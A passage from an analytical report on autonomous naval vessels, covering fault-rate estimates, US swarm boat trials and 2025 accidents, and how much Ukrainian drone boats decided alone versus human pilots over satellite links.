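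The 2,000-hour figure is an assumption, but under this model it is almost exactly the time between faults needed to meet the Overlord planners' target of completing 70 percent of 30-day missions. The calculation therefore describes vessels about as reliable as the Pentagon once hoped.

| Time at sea | One vessel has no fault | None of five vessels has a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 99% | 93% |
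| 5 days | 94% | 74% |
| 14 days | 85% | 43% |
| 30 days | 70% | 17% |

At this level of reliability the objection is too strong. A group would usually get through five silent days with everything working, and most vessels would still be running after a month. If the average were 200 hours, the chance of the whole group going five days without a fault would fall to 5 percent, and the engineer would have a much stronger case. The Navy hasn't published fault rates for the new vessels, so it is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth. When Leidos delivered Seahawk, it said the vessel's systems could run for months without maintenance, but that was a claim about the design.

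Passing the 720-hour test once would be limited evidence of reliability, because a vessel that averaged only 447 hours between faults would still have a 20 percent chance of passing. HII's 28-hour run is weaker evidence still, since a vessel averaging 200 hours between faults would complete it 87 percent of the time. Several vessels each running for 30 days would provide much better evidence than one, and with 30 vessels on order the Navy could collect it fairly quickly.

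The test also covers only part of the vessel. Even when propulsion and electrical power work, salt can cloud a camera or a satellite terminal can fail. The terminal failure is more troubling here because the vessel can keep traveling for weeks while unable to report what it is doing, so an equipment fault can itself create unmonitored time.

Each breakdown adds to the group controller's decisions because the work has to be divided again. Over 30 days, an average of 1.5 of the five vessels would have at least one fault. Poor reliability shortens missions, but it also supports part of the argument that longer missions mean more decisions.

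Whether an operator or the controller makes those decisions still depends on the communications link. An operator will almost always be available when a fault occurs if the group is in contact for 99 percent of the month. If the group loses contact for five days, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one vessel will have a fault in that time and the controller will have to reassign that vessel's work without an operator.

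With spare machinery, the controller would lose fewer vessels but would more often have to plan around one that had become slow. Suppose each of the five vessels has two engines, each averaging 2,000 hours between failures, and can continue on either one, as the T38 did for two days. The chance that every vessel can still move after 30 days rises from 17 percent with one engine each to 62 percent with two. But the chance that all ten engines survive the month is under 3 percent.

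Faults are probably less independent than they are in the model. Vessels from one yard share the same pumps, filters and software, and may meet the same storm. Shared causes make it more likely that the whole group lasts the month, but also that several vessels fail in the same week. Several failures at once are harder for a controller, which might have to either abandon the patrol or leave behind the vessels that can't keep up. Filters and bearings also wear out, so faults should become more frequent late in a mission. If the commander has saved radio silence for the final approach, the group will be least able to radio for help when faults are more frequent.

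## What swarming boat demonstrations left the software to decide

The Navy's long voyages show little about group controllers, because hardly any tested several vessels dividing up work. Trials with groups of small boats are better evidence. In some, software chose which boat approached an unknown vessel, judged whether that vessel looked suspicious and kept a boat trailing it. But most of these trials took place close to shore, and none lasted anywhere near the weeks a medium vessel can spend at sea.

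### The James River and Chesapeake Bay trials

Over two weeks in August 2014, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) ran as many as 13 boats on the James River in Virginia. The boats used CARACaS, a kit of software and sensors that lets almost any small boat steer itself. ONR's *The Future Is Now* (2014) reports that they first escorted a valuable ship, then sped off and swarmed around a vessel playing the enemy when it appeared.

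Defense Daily reported that the boats chose their own routes and that each one decided on its own whether to stay with the ship or encircle the intruder. People may have steered some of them, since the Office said the boats ran under "either autonomous or remote control". A sailor supervising the mission would have had to initiate any weapons fire.

If all 13 boats run the same software, detect the same threat and decide alone, they may all chase it and leave the ship unguarded. An enemy could exploit this with a decoy. The Office's next trial dealt with this problem by having the boats share information and divide up the work.

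That trial took place on the lower Chesapeake Bay in September and October 2016, according to WorkBoat, and used only four boats. People assigned the group a large area of open water to patrol as part of a harbour's defences. The Office of Naval Research's *Autonomous Swarmboats* (2016) describes how the software handled the rest of the patrol in roughly five steps.

1. **Detect.** A boat's radar or another sensor picked up an unknown vessel entering the area. All four boats worked from a common picture, so a contact that one boat detected was available to the others.
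2. **Choose a boat.** The group settled which boat would approach. The Office didn't publish the rule, but a simple one would send whichever boat could arrive soonest. At 20 knots, boats one, two, three and five nautical miles away would need 3, 6, 9 and 15 minutes.
3. **Classify.** The chosen boat approached quickly and classified the vessel as harmless or suspicious. The Office had improved the software's ability to classify vessels from images since 2014.
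4. **Track or trail.** The boat called on others to help follow the vessel, while the rest kept patrolling.
5. **Report.** The group sent status updates to a human supervisor throughout.

In one run, two vessels playing intruders arrived a few minutes apart. Robert Brizzolara, the programme's manager, told reporters that the group assigned one boat to trail the first intruder, then another to trail the second. This was an advance on 2014 because the second assignment depended on the first.

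The Office's account of the patrol ends with trailing and reporting and doesn't mention weapons, so the 2014 rule that a sailor must initiate fire is the only published statement about engagement authority in either trial.

Classification was probably the most consequential decision the Office delegated, and a staged trial is a poor test of it. Suppose the software is right 95 percent of the time about both harmless and hostile vessels, and one vessel in 100 is hostile. Out of 100 vessels, it would flag about one hostile and five harmless, so about five of every six flagged vessels would be harmless. In a trial where both intruders play the enemy, the same software would look nearly perfect.

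Rear Admiral Matthew Klunder, then the Navy's head of research, said in 2014 that autonomous boats could have stopped the attack on the destroyer Cole, in which a small boat full of explosives killed 17 sailors off Yemen in 2000. Such boats could have met the attackers farther from the ship. But harbours are full of small craft with good reasons to be there, and the software would have had to identify the attackers' boat before a sailor could decide whether to fire.

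### Group trials in 2025 and 2026

Navies and journalists use the word "swarm" for very different arrangements. In October 2025 the Royal Navy described an exercise in which five 7.2-metre Rattler boats escorted warships off Scotland during 72 hours of training. The BBC's *Navy 'wolf pack' drone boats in warship trial success* reported that the boats "swarmed" around two ships, but sailors, marines and soldiers piloted them remotely from a vessel in Portsmouth, 500 miles away (Royal Navy, 2025). The exercise lasted much longer than a typical demonstration run and left much less for software to decide. It also supports the view that an operator with a good link can be as useful on the third day as on the first.

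At the other extreme, the Pentagon's Joint Staff sponsored a demonstration with three boats from MARTAC, the maker of the T38. The boats zigzagged between set waypoints, each running software that recognizes vessels using the boat's own sensors. When one boat confirmed a contact of interest, its message to the others triggered an interception, and all three overtook the contact and held formation around it. Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy* calls this "fully autonomous" swarming, though the article is favorable to the makers. It mentions no human approval between recognition and pursuit. The attack was simulated, so the boats never reached the step that would normally need a person's permission.

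In June 2026, US soldiers in the Philippines put boats to more practical use, sending them ahead of an Army supply ship as it approached the port of Casiguran with Philippine troops and vehicles aboard. *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the boats steered themselves, looked for possible threats and sent what they found to people on land. A soldier said the escort began about six miles out. At an assumed 10 knots, the trip would have taken a little over half an hour.

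| Trial | Boats | Published length | What the software settled | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James River, 2014 | Up to 13 | Two weeks of demonstrations | Routes, and whether to escort or encircle | Supervised, and kept control of any weapons fire |
| Chesapeake Bay, 2016 | 4 | Held over September and October | Who approaches, classification, trailing | Set the patrol area and received reports |
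| Navy software test, 2025 | 8 | – | – | Gave "minimal" input |
| Scientific Systems, 2025 | 9 | One week | Search, monitoring, rerouting and engagement, by the company's account | One operator set the rules, intent and authorities |
| Royal Navy Rattlers, 2025 | 5 | 72 hours of training | Probably little | Piloted the boats remotely |
| Joint Staff demonstration | 3 | – | Recognition, interception, formation | Set the waypoints |
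| Casiguran escort, 2026 | – | Last six miles of a voyage | Navigation, spotting possible threats | Launched the boats and received their reports |

Other recent exercises with uncrewed boats revealed little about the boats' software. Keenan's *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026* (2026) describes how American sailors used GARCs to play attackers in June 2026 so that NATO crews could practise spotting them. Four months later, off California, a single uncrewed boat launched several underwater drones in simulated attacks on ships beyond the horizon. MarineLink's *SubSea Craft, NSI Demonstrate Autonomous Systems in Maritime Exercise* (2026) praises the drones' accuracy but doesn't mention who chose the targets.

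The Pentagon's most ambitious work on boat groups is Autonomous Collaborative Teaming. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, runs the project. In November 2024 it chose Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to write the software. The office wanted software that could automatically coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of uncrewed craft in the air, on land and at sea, according to Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024).

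The published results are more modest. The unit bought eight small boats for the project, in addition to an earlier prototype whose specification included several boats working together. The U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)*, last updated in August 2025, lists the assessments the prototype passed, which covered how it handled waves and how well it operated by itself. The Navy approved further production on that basis, before publishing any comparable result for a group.

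### Can one person direct many boats?

Several companies say that one person can run a group of vessels. Scientific Systems makes the strongest claim, that one operator was enough for its nine boats in August 2025. Leidos and the software company Havoc want one person to coordinate aircraft, boats and underwater craft together, but NextGen Defense reports that they are still building that system.

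The Navy has made a similar claim about Leviathan, software it developed and used to run eight small boats in a 2025 test. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* quotes the Navy as saying that Leviathan gives a single operator the ability "to manage multiple unmanned vessels". Because the Navy is describing its own software, the claim is hardly independent. The Navy didn't publish how many boats each person managed in the test or how often anyone had to step in.

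A rough calculation shows why those figures matter. If each boat needs two minutes of attention every half hour, one person could in theory look after 15 boats, but only if they need help at different times. If a squall makes nine boats need help at once, the last one waits 16 minutes. At 20 knots, it would travel more than five nautical miles in that time. A claim that one operator directed nine boats on a calm day is therefore believable, but it is weak evidence that one operator could manage them in bad weather.

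The most useful outside judgement concerns just two boats, which HII tested in December 2025. In a memorandum quoted by HII (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit judged them suitable for crossing hundreds of miles of contested water, loitering while watching for threats and then "sprinting to interdict" a vessel that tries to get away. The unit's opinion is worth more than the builder's because it is a customer, although HII chose which passages to publish. The memorandum describes what the boats can do but doesn't give the length of any test, which matters because loitering for a week before a sprint is very different from loitering for an hour.

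An exercise in which an "autonomous swarm" sank the retired American frigate Simpson showed a lack of staff dedicated to coordinating robotic systems, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The article predicts that the Navy will create robotics officer posts aboard the ships that launch uncrewed craft.

### Trials without a link

A group of boats that works well with a radio link might behave differently without one. If two boats can't reach each other, both may chase the same contact, or neither may, because each assumes the other has gone. Organizers could easily test this by switching off the radios halfway through a patrol, but public accounts of such a test with boats are hard to find.

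Scientific Systems says its software lets a mission continue through "intermittent or lost communications", but its account of the August test doesn't describe anyone cutting the link. U.S. Navy researchers came closer to such a test in an experiment they described in March 2026. Over two weeks in South Carolina, they stress-tested more than 40 communications technologies, using crewed and uncrewed systems on land, at sea and in the air. They aimed to test the equipment that keeps people connected, not the decisions that boats make after it fails.

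The Defense Innovation Unit has split its work similarly. When it ordered the teaming software, it also hired four other companies to build more resilient links, according to Defense Daily's *DIU Announces Awardees For Replicator Command And Control, And Autonomous Teaming*. Better links would reduce the time vessels spend unmonitored, and better teaming software would make that time less risky. Paying for both is sensible, but testing the software with the links broken would be more informative than successful tests of each on its own.

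### The accidents of 2025

News investigations describe group trials less favourably than official announcements do. Three accidents in three months involved boats from or alongside Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023 and aimed to deliver thousands of drones within two years.

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's software for directing many drones at once. The boats rejected their inputs and idled, and crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the episode, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* excerpts its report. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration.

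It isn't clear how many of the 30 failed. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* put the number at over a dozen. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reported that Anduril spoke of "several" boats and said it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. Either way, boats with the same software failed together. Stopping may have been the safe response for each boat, but it left them drifting as hazards that people had to collect by hand.

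The second accident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, California. A support boat was towing a GARC out to sea when the GARC suddenly accelerated, although its engine was in neutral and its autonomy software was supposedly off. The GARC swerved from side to side on its tow line, capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water. It then turned back towards him, and the captain of another boat steered between them. The episode lasted about three minutes.

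Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted at length in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), traces the accident to an operator on the dock who accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomy mode. Once that mode was on, the L3Harris software tried to keep the GARC at least 80 metres from every other object. That makes sense in open water, but a boat on a tow line can't keep that far away, which probably explains some of the swerving. Investigators couldn't say why the GARC turned back.

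The Navy told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had started the uncrewed boat's engine, but it didn't say whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

In July, during another test off California, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one of the boats, and BlackSea, which makes the GARC, built the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

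A source told Reuters, which obtained the videos in August 2025, that a mixture of software failures and human error caused both the June and July accidents. The source said communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other companies. This is a drawback of the separate, swappable programs that the Pentagon has wanted since its Overlord planning. Swapping programs lets the Pentagon avoid depending on one company, but each new combination needs testing because two programs that work well separately can misinterpret each other's data.

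Engineers made some simple changes afterward, adding a physical button to block accidental commands and making the boats display their current mode prominently. The Navy halted activity after the June accident and introduced new safety procedures, and rival companies began sharing safety lessons. Reuters reported that the Defense Innovation Unit also indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million and that the Navy office that bought the boats came under review. L3Harris said it stood behind its software and did not employ the operator who caused the June accident.

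Manson writes that in mid-2025 Replicator's creators weren't yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel or sending one into a scenario where it had to coordinate with others. A year later three Saronic boats took part in the American strikes on Bandar Abbas, so the Navy's caution about weapons, at least, didn't last long.

### What a few hours can't show

The trials are fairly good evidence about which decisions a navy can delegate. Software can divide a small patrol area among four boats, send one to inspect an unknown vessel and reassign another when a second unknown vessel appears. The accidents don't undermine this evidence, since they mostly came from switching modes and connecting systems. But they show how much the trials relied on people nearby, who pulled a captain from the water and towed in the boats that had stopped, help that a group 500 miles offshore wouldn't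 have.

A short trial can also leave out decisions that arise only during longer tasks. The average number of boats busy trailing equals the number of vessels that arrive per hour multiplied by the hours spent following each one. If an unknown vessel arrives every three hours and a boat follows it for two, fewer than one of the four boats is busy on average. If each pursuit lasts nine hours, the average rises to three. The fourth boat must then patrol the whole area, and the controller will often have to decide which suspicious vessel to abandon. In the 2016 run, two intruders occupied half the group, and the organizers could end the exercise before anyone had to make that choice.

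### One hour against ten days

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that isolates the effect of endurance. To do so, the Navy would test the same group with the same software, task and written orders, in some runs for an hour and in others for ten days, and log every decision.

Small boats would struggle with the ten-day run, since a GARC lasts less than five days even at 6 knots. Four of the Navy's new medium vessels could manage it, because ten days at 8 knots is 1,920 nautical miles, well within the range the Navy requires of them at a much higher speed. About once every four hours, at random, the organizers could stage an event such as a trawler crossing the patrol area, a distress call or a vessel that refuses to identify itself. The ten-day run would include about 60 events, and so would 240 one-hour runs, which would take a month at eight a day.

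Each log entry should record what the sensors detected, what options the controller had, which order permitted its choice and whether anyone could later undo the result. Course changes to avoid traffic should go in a separate file, because they would make the other entries hard to find. Officers could then read the other entries without knowing which kind of run they came from, and mark the decisions they would have wanted to make themselves.

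The Navy should do both kinds of run twice, once with a working link and once with the vessels silent. For safety, a crewed ship would follow at a distance, able to stop the vessels. The silent runs would therefore still be monitored, but the controller could not send requests for help, which is the condition that matters here.

If the officers marked 60 decisions from the silent one-hour runs and 90 from the silent ten-day run, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, provided the decisions were independent. But one storm could cause a cluster of decisions, so the Navy would need to repeat the long run several times. A higher hourly count late in the mission would support the view that endurance adds decisions. If the hourly count stayed flat, the ten-day run would just contain more hours of the same work. If a working link brought the count close to zero in both kinds of run,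 the lack of communications would be the better explanation.

Because the orders stay the same, the experiment would measure only how much of its discretion a controller uses, but the case for endurance also implies that commanders grant more discretion before a long mission. The Navy could test this in a classroom before the first of the new medium vessels arrives. It could give forty officers the same patrol to plan, tell half of them that it lasts an hour and the other half that it lasts ten days, and compare how many decisions their orders leave to the software.

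## Who made the decisions in Ukraine's Black Sea drone boat attacks

In the Ukrainian drone boat attacks with the most detailed public accounts, software handled much of the journey and human pilots usually took over for the final run. Ukraine had almost no navy left after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so two of its agencies developed small explosive USVs to ram Russian ships. Group 13, a military intelligence unit, operates the Magura boats, and the SBU, the domestic security service, has the Sea Baby. These boats have faced gunfire and jamming, which none of the American trials included.

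The evidence is skewed, however. Much of what is public about the Magura comes from Group 13's commander, who goes by "Thirteen" and has good reason to praise his unit and conceal its methods. The published videos are also biased, because a boat sends footage over the same kind of link its pilot needs to steer it. A boat that attacked without contact would usually leave no video to release, so the videos probably overstate how often pilots were in control.

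### Five attacks

Ukraine rarely discloses launch points, so the distances below, except the one for the Ivanovets, are rough estimates of the sea route from Odesa. The times assume a speed of 22 knots, the Magura V5's cruising speed according to Georgetown Security Studies Review, although some of the boats were other models. A dash means there is no firm public figure or account.

| Attack | Boats | Distance (nautical miles) | Hours under way | Who steered | Who chose the target |
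|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevastopol, October 2022 | 7, by Russia's count | 160 | 7 | Probably remote pilots | – |
| Ivanovets, February 2024 | 10 | Over 110 | 5 | Autopilot in transit, then probably pilots | Military intelligence |
| Su-30 fighters, May 2025 | – | 370 | 17 | Remote pilots | – |
| Tankers off Turkey, November 2025 | – | 290 | 13 | – | Probably SBU planners |
| Merkury and Angara, November 2026 | 7 | – | – | – | Probably SBU planners |

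The Sevastopol attack began before dawn on 29 October 2022. The city's Russian governor counted nine aerial drones and seven boats. The BBC's *Ukraine war* reports that the SBU ran the operation and that its targets included the flagship Admiral Makarov. Zablotskyi, a naval warfare expert, writes that pilots could guide Ukraine's early boats remotely from up to 400 kilometres away. Sevastopol is about 300 kilometres from Odesa, so pilots could have steered the boats the whole way. A former navy captain told The Kyiv Independent that he knew of no precedent for using air and sea drones together like this. It is still unclear whether one team directed both groups or the groups only kept to the same schedule.

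Software could have had a larger role in the attack on aircraft. In May 2025, Magura V7 boats shot down two Su-30 fighters with Sidewinder missiles, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). Ukraine initially announced only one. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian maritime drone shoots down Russian fighter jet in ‘historic strike’* (2025) placed the attack at the Novorossiysk naval base and said it would be the first time a naval drone had destroyed a combat aircraft, if the reports were accurate.

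A Sidewinder missile homes in on its target's heat without further help, but a person or a computer must first choose the aircraft and fire. A fighter flying at 500 knots, for example, covers ten nautical miles in 72 seconds. That may be enough time for the boat's remote pilot to respond if they are already watching the sky, but not if they are looking at another screen. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, had said a year earlier that specialists were training an AI system to find, track and shoot down aircraft. Nobody has disclosed whether such a system helped in May 2025.

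On 28 November 2025 the SBU used Sea Babies against two tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, off Turkey's Black Sea coast. Both belonged to the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil in defiance of sanctions. A boat's camera can't show who owns a ship or which sanctions list it is on, so people almost certainly chose these targets in advance. Public accounts don't establish how the boats coordinated or how much of the approach their software handled.

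The most important attack of 2026 took place in the Mediterranean on 22 November, when Ukrainian boats sank the corvette Merkury at its dock in Benghazi, Libya. Ukraine said it had also disabled a cargo ship (Stockwell, Harvey and Lendon, *Ukrainian drones sink Russian warship in North Africa*, 2026). The SBU said it had launched seven boats from a mothership. Altman and Rogoway judged this more likely than not in *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack* (2026), but warned that the claim could be misdirection.

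The Associated Press instead reported a launch from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya. If the base was near Tripoli, the trip was about 350 nautical miles and would have taken 16 hours at 22 knots, whereas a mothership could have released the boats an hour away. The two accounts agree more closely on the number of boats. According to *Beyond the Black Sea*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, Libyan officials said they had intercepted at least four boats and that two had hit the corvette. Counting one more for the cargo ship brings the total to at least seven.

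The SBU wrote that its boats "located the targets", which could mean that software searched for them or that pilots found them on a screen. It hasn't disclosed who steered or over what link. A docked ship is an easy target for an autopilot because it stays at known coordinates. But satellite images in Altman and Rogoway's *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (2026) show that the boats had to travel some way inside the port to reach the ship.

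### How the Ivanovets sank

The Ivanovets attack is the best documented of the five. The missile corvette was more than 130 miles (about 113 nautical miles) from the nearest Ukrainian port, according to TWZ's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Navy Missile Corvette In Drone Boat Attack*. At cruising speed the boats would have needed

113 ÷ 22 ≈ 5.1 hours

A route half as long again to avoid Russian patrols would have taken nearly eight hours. The V5 would cover its full range of 450 nautical miles in only about 20 hours at the same speed, so this mission lasted hours rather than weeks. Budanov wouldn't disclose the launch point, and launching from a mothership would have shortened the trip.

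One of the pilots described the transit to Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina for *A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis sunk a warship*. Pilots control the boats through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and can program the long crossing in advance. Someone watches the boat throughout and often steers the final run by hand. The crossing was therefore monitored, by the definition used here, even while the autopilot was steering.

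How the ten boats assembled is less clear. The U.S. Naval Institute places the fight on Lake Donuzlav, a saltwater inlet about six nautical miles across at its widest that opens only through a narrow channel. Boats would have had to bunch up or queue to enter, so a waiting point nearby seems likely. But TWZ puts the ship near the inlet, and Group 13 hasn't said whether the boats gathered beforehand.

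The boats then struck one after another. In Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a “bully”* (2024), Thirteen calls the first boat in such an attack a "bully" that "just has to start a fight", no matter where it hits. In the video of the attack on the Ivanovets, one boat turned sharply and hit the stern. Another zigzagged through cannon fire and struck the port side near the stern, and a third hit amidships, where an earlier explosion had torn a large gash. Ukraine claimed six hits, but the video appears to show three, and a Russian Telegram channel also reported three.

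A pilot may have steered the zigzags. The Naval Institute compares them to "chasing splashes", a tactic in which a destroyer steers towards where the enemy's last shot missed, because the gunners are about to correct their aim away from that spot. Thirteen told the BBC that Russian tracer rounds show his pilots where the fire is coming from and which way to turn. Software could learn to do the same, so the zigzags alone don't prove that a person was steering.

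To steer a boat into an existing hole, the pilot probably used the camera of another boat that was holding back, since parts of the video show one boat's attack from a separate viewpoint. But Group 13 hasn't confirmed this, and the pilot could also have spotted the hole through the attacking boat's own camera.

If pilots coordinated this way, they did the work of a group controller, deciding which boat went next and where to aim. RUSI, a London defence think tank, notes that most cheap uncrewed platforms still need one operator each. An attack with ten boats may therefore have needed about ten pilots, though Group 13 doesn't disclose its numbers.

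### When plans changed at sea

Two weeks later, Group 13's boats were looking for a different ship when new intelligence showed the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov heading towards them. Operators redirected the boats and sank the Kunikov, Thirteen told Ukrainska Pravda. People handled the change of target over the link, although unexpected targets are among the events said to force commanders to give a controller more discretion.

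Operators also decided how to get past harbour defences. If a barrier of barges or old ships blocks the way, an operator can order the first boat to blow itself up and clear a path for the others. That decision can't be undone. In the strait-watching examples, a group controller out of contact would have had to make similar choices about which vessel to risk.

The hunt for the patrol ship Sergei Kotov in March 2024 lasted almost two days, which makes it more useful for judging endurance. NV's *How Ukrainian naval drones force Russian fleet to abandon Crimea* (2024) reports that eight Maguras took part. Three suffered damage and five hit the ship. A Russian account carried by TWZ describes ten boats and a 20-minute battle in which the fifth boat immobilised the ship. Before the Kotov sank, its crew tried to escape by sailing among civilian vessels, and someone had to keep telling the ship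 apart from them.

A V5 can cruise for only about 20 hours, so the boats must have spent much of those two days waiting in an area, whether by drifting, moving slowly or taking turns. According to NV, the boats run on autopilot for most of a mission, and pilots take over for the attack after learning that a ship has left port. Operators seem to have kept watch while the boats waited, since Thirteen told the BBC that they must stay focused throughout hunts that can last for days.

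Long hunts give commanders a reason to let software do some of the watching. With one pilot per boat, a five-hour attack by eight boats needs eight pilots, but a two-day hunt in eight-hour shifts needs 24. A longer hunt would not need more, because the same 24 could in principle watch the boats for two weeks. With the same shifts, the US Navy could keep one person watching each of about 70 medium vessels around the clock with 210 people, before allowing for leave, which is fewer than the crew of one destroyer. Constant human watch therefore looks practical for large vessels, but much less so for thousands of small ones.

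### Dependence on satellite links

Two-way satellite links, including Starlink, were the main technology behind the campaign, according to RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*. These links carry video to the pilot and commands back to the boat. Thirteen said a pilot could control a Magura from anywhere with an internet connection and that the boat has back-ups if the main connection fails. The manufacturer also offers a mesh radio, which passes signals from one unit to the next through an airborne relay.

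Ukraine's aerial campaign has a similar dependence. In 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told PBS that his units could destroy even the best-defended targets wherever Starlink reached across Crimea. He was not talking specifically about boats, but he described his forces' reach by where Starlink works rather than how far a drone can fly.

Whoever controls the network can therefore stop an attack. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, originally said that Musk had ordered coverage near Crimea switched off in 2022 as Ukrainian boats approached the Russian fleet. The boats lost contact and washed ashore. Musk replied that coverage there had never been active and that he had refused an emergency request to turn it on. Isaacson accepted the correction.

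The two versions differ over whether Musk cut off an attack or declined to enable one. In both, Musk, an executive outside the Ukrainian chain of command, decided whether pilots could steer boats to Sevastopol, and the boats' software did not complete the attack on its own. TWZ reported that a Ukrainian boat turned up on a beach at Sevastopol in September 2022, but it isn't clear whether it came from the same attempt.

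On 24 July 2025 a software failure took down Starlink around the world for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported that it was out along the entire front. A Magura at cruising speed would have travelled about 55 nautical miles in that time. Public accounts of boats at sea during the outage are hard to find, so there is no good evidence whether they switched to other links, stopped or kept going.

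Other failures are only slightly better documented. Group 13 had communication problems during its first successful attack, in May 2023, when three boats approached the intelligence ship Ivan Khurs in fog. Russian sailors damaged two of the boats, and the third hit the ship, which returned home damaged. NV doesn't explain how the communication problems affected the attack. *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified* (Sutton, 2026) includes a photograph of another boat that had washed up in Romania. That boat may have lost contact, run out of fuel or broken down.

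Ukraine has not published what its boats do when they lose contact with their operators, which is information Russia could exploit. Public evidence shows that contact sometimes failed and that boats sometimes drifted ashore, but not that any boat lost contact, chose a new target and attacked it.

### What officials announced and what appeared in combat

Ukraine's agencies and manufacturers now advertise far more autonomy than they did in 2022. Many of their claims are plausible, but combat footage rarely shows whether a person or a program made a particular decision.

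| Ability | Announced | Seen in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite positioning | Magura specifications list inertial and visual guidance | No clear public case |
| Automatic target search and tracking | Part operator, part AI in late 2025 | Hits, but no sign of which did the work |
| Longer range | An upgraded Sea Baby that can travel 1,500 kilometres | Attacks on Sochi and Benghazi |
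| Waiting in an area | Boats with early-warning radar, in tests | The two-day Kotov hunt, with operators watching |
| Fighting other drones | A boat carrying 27 AI-guided interceptors | Two wins over Russian boats; one aerial drone shot down |

Inertial guidance estimates a boat's position from its own movements, and visual guidance compares camera images with known features. Either could keep a boat on course when jamming blocks satellite positioning. But evidence that a boat navigated without help doesn't show that it chose its own target.

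Thirteen gave the clearest statement on targets in a late 2025 Associated Press interview, carried by the Milwaukee Independent. "Right now, target search is a combined process", he said. He expected future boats to search independently, distinguish civilian vessels from military ones and make more of the decisions. This is fairly good evidence that Group 13 did not yet have fully independent boats, since the head of a drone unit has little reason to understate what his technology can do, although he may want to hide it from Russia.

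The SBU said its upgraded Sea Baby could travel 1,500 kilometres, up from 1,000, and had AI-assisted targeting (Lukatsky and Gatopoulos, *Ukraine unveils upgraded sea drone for Black Sea strike missions*, 2025). At a steady 22 knots, it would run out of fuel after about 37 hours. The extra range mostly puts distant ports within reach. In September 2026 Ukrainian boats struck Sochi for the first time (Altman, *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi*, 2026). Sochi is roughly 450 nautical miles from Odesa by sea, about the limit of a Magura V5's range.

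Sutton identified the boats at Benghazi as a variant of the Sargan-3000, which the SBU calls the Sea Baby II. Zoria's *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (2026) reports that the same type sank the Izumrud in July 2026 and had beaten two Russian drone boats by November. The headline of Cawley's *First ever battle between two autonomous naval drones 'won' by Ukraine* (2026) calls both boats in the first duel autonomous, but also credits a "remote weapon turret". If a person was aiming the gun, "autonomous" here means little more than "uncrewed".

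Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Navy just showed the Barracuda sea drone leading a three-drone strike* describes removing humans "from the point of contact". That phrase fits the evidence better. Nobody was aboard the boat that shot down a Russian Shahed drone in April 2026 or the one that landed an armed ground robot on the Kinburn Spit in July, but people may still have been directing them.

Ukraine is also giving its boats jobs that involve more waiting. In December 2026 it tested boats carrying Polish radars to give early warning of air attack, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Tests Naval Drones Equipped with Polish SKYctrl Radars* (2026). A radar boat would probably need to stay out for a long time and decide very little, much like the US Navy's Saildrones.

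Counts of Ukraine's "drone" attacks on ships can also mislead. The Straits Times' *Ukrainian drones hunt Russian ships in Black Sea* (2026) reports attacks on more than 180 vessels near Crimea, but the unit it describes flies aerial drones, so those attacks aren't evidence of how drone boats operate.

### Jamming and the last few minutes

The piloted attacks support the view that how much a boat decides alone depends more on its contact with operators than on the length of its mission. Operators with a working link redirected boats, timed the attack and followed a ship through civilian traffic, both on a trip of a few hours and on a two-day hunt. The software did not visibly decide more on its own during the longer mission.

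Jamming is a reason to delegate decisions to the boat on missions of any length. Russia uses electronic warfare to protect its bases, so a boat is most likely to lose its link near the target. If jamming blocked every link within five nautical miles of a harbour, a distance chosen for illustration, a boat attacking at 42 knots would be out of contact for about seven minutes. On a five-hour mission, the boat would be in contact about 98 percent of the time, but not during the attack itself.

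The software's decisions in those minutes would depend on the target. The boat could reach a moored ship by holding its course. A ship moving at 20 knots would travel 2.4 nautical miles in that time, so the boat would have to track it, although a pilot could have chosen it before the link failed. If the ship passed behind a ferry, as the Kotov might have done, the software would have to judge which hull to follow or whether to break off the attack. The software comes close to choosing whom to attack only in this last case.

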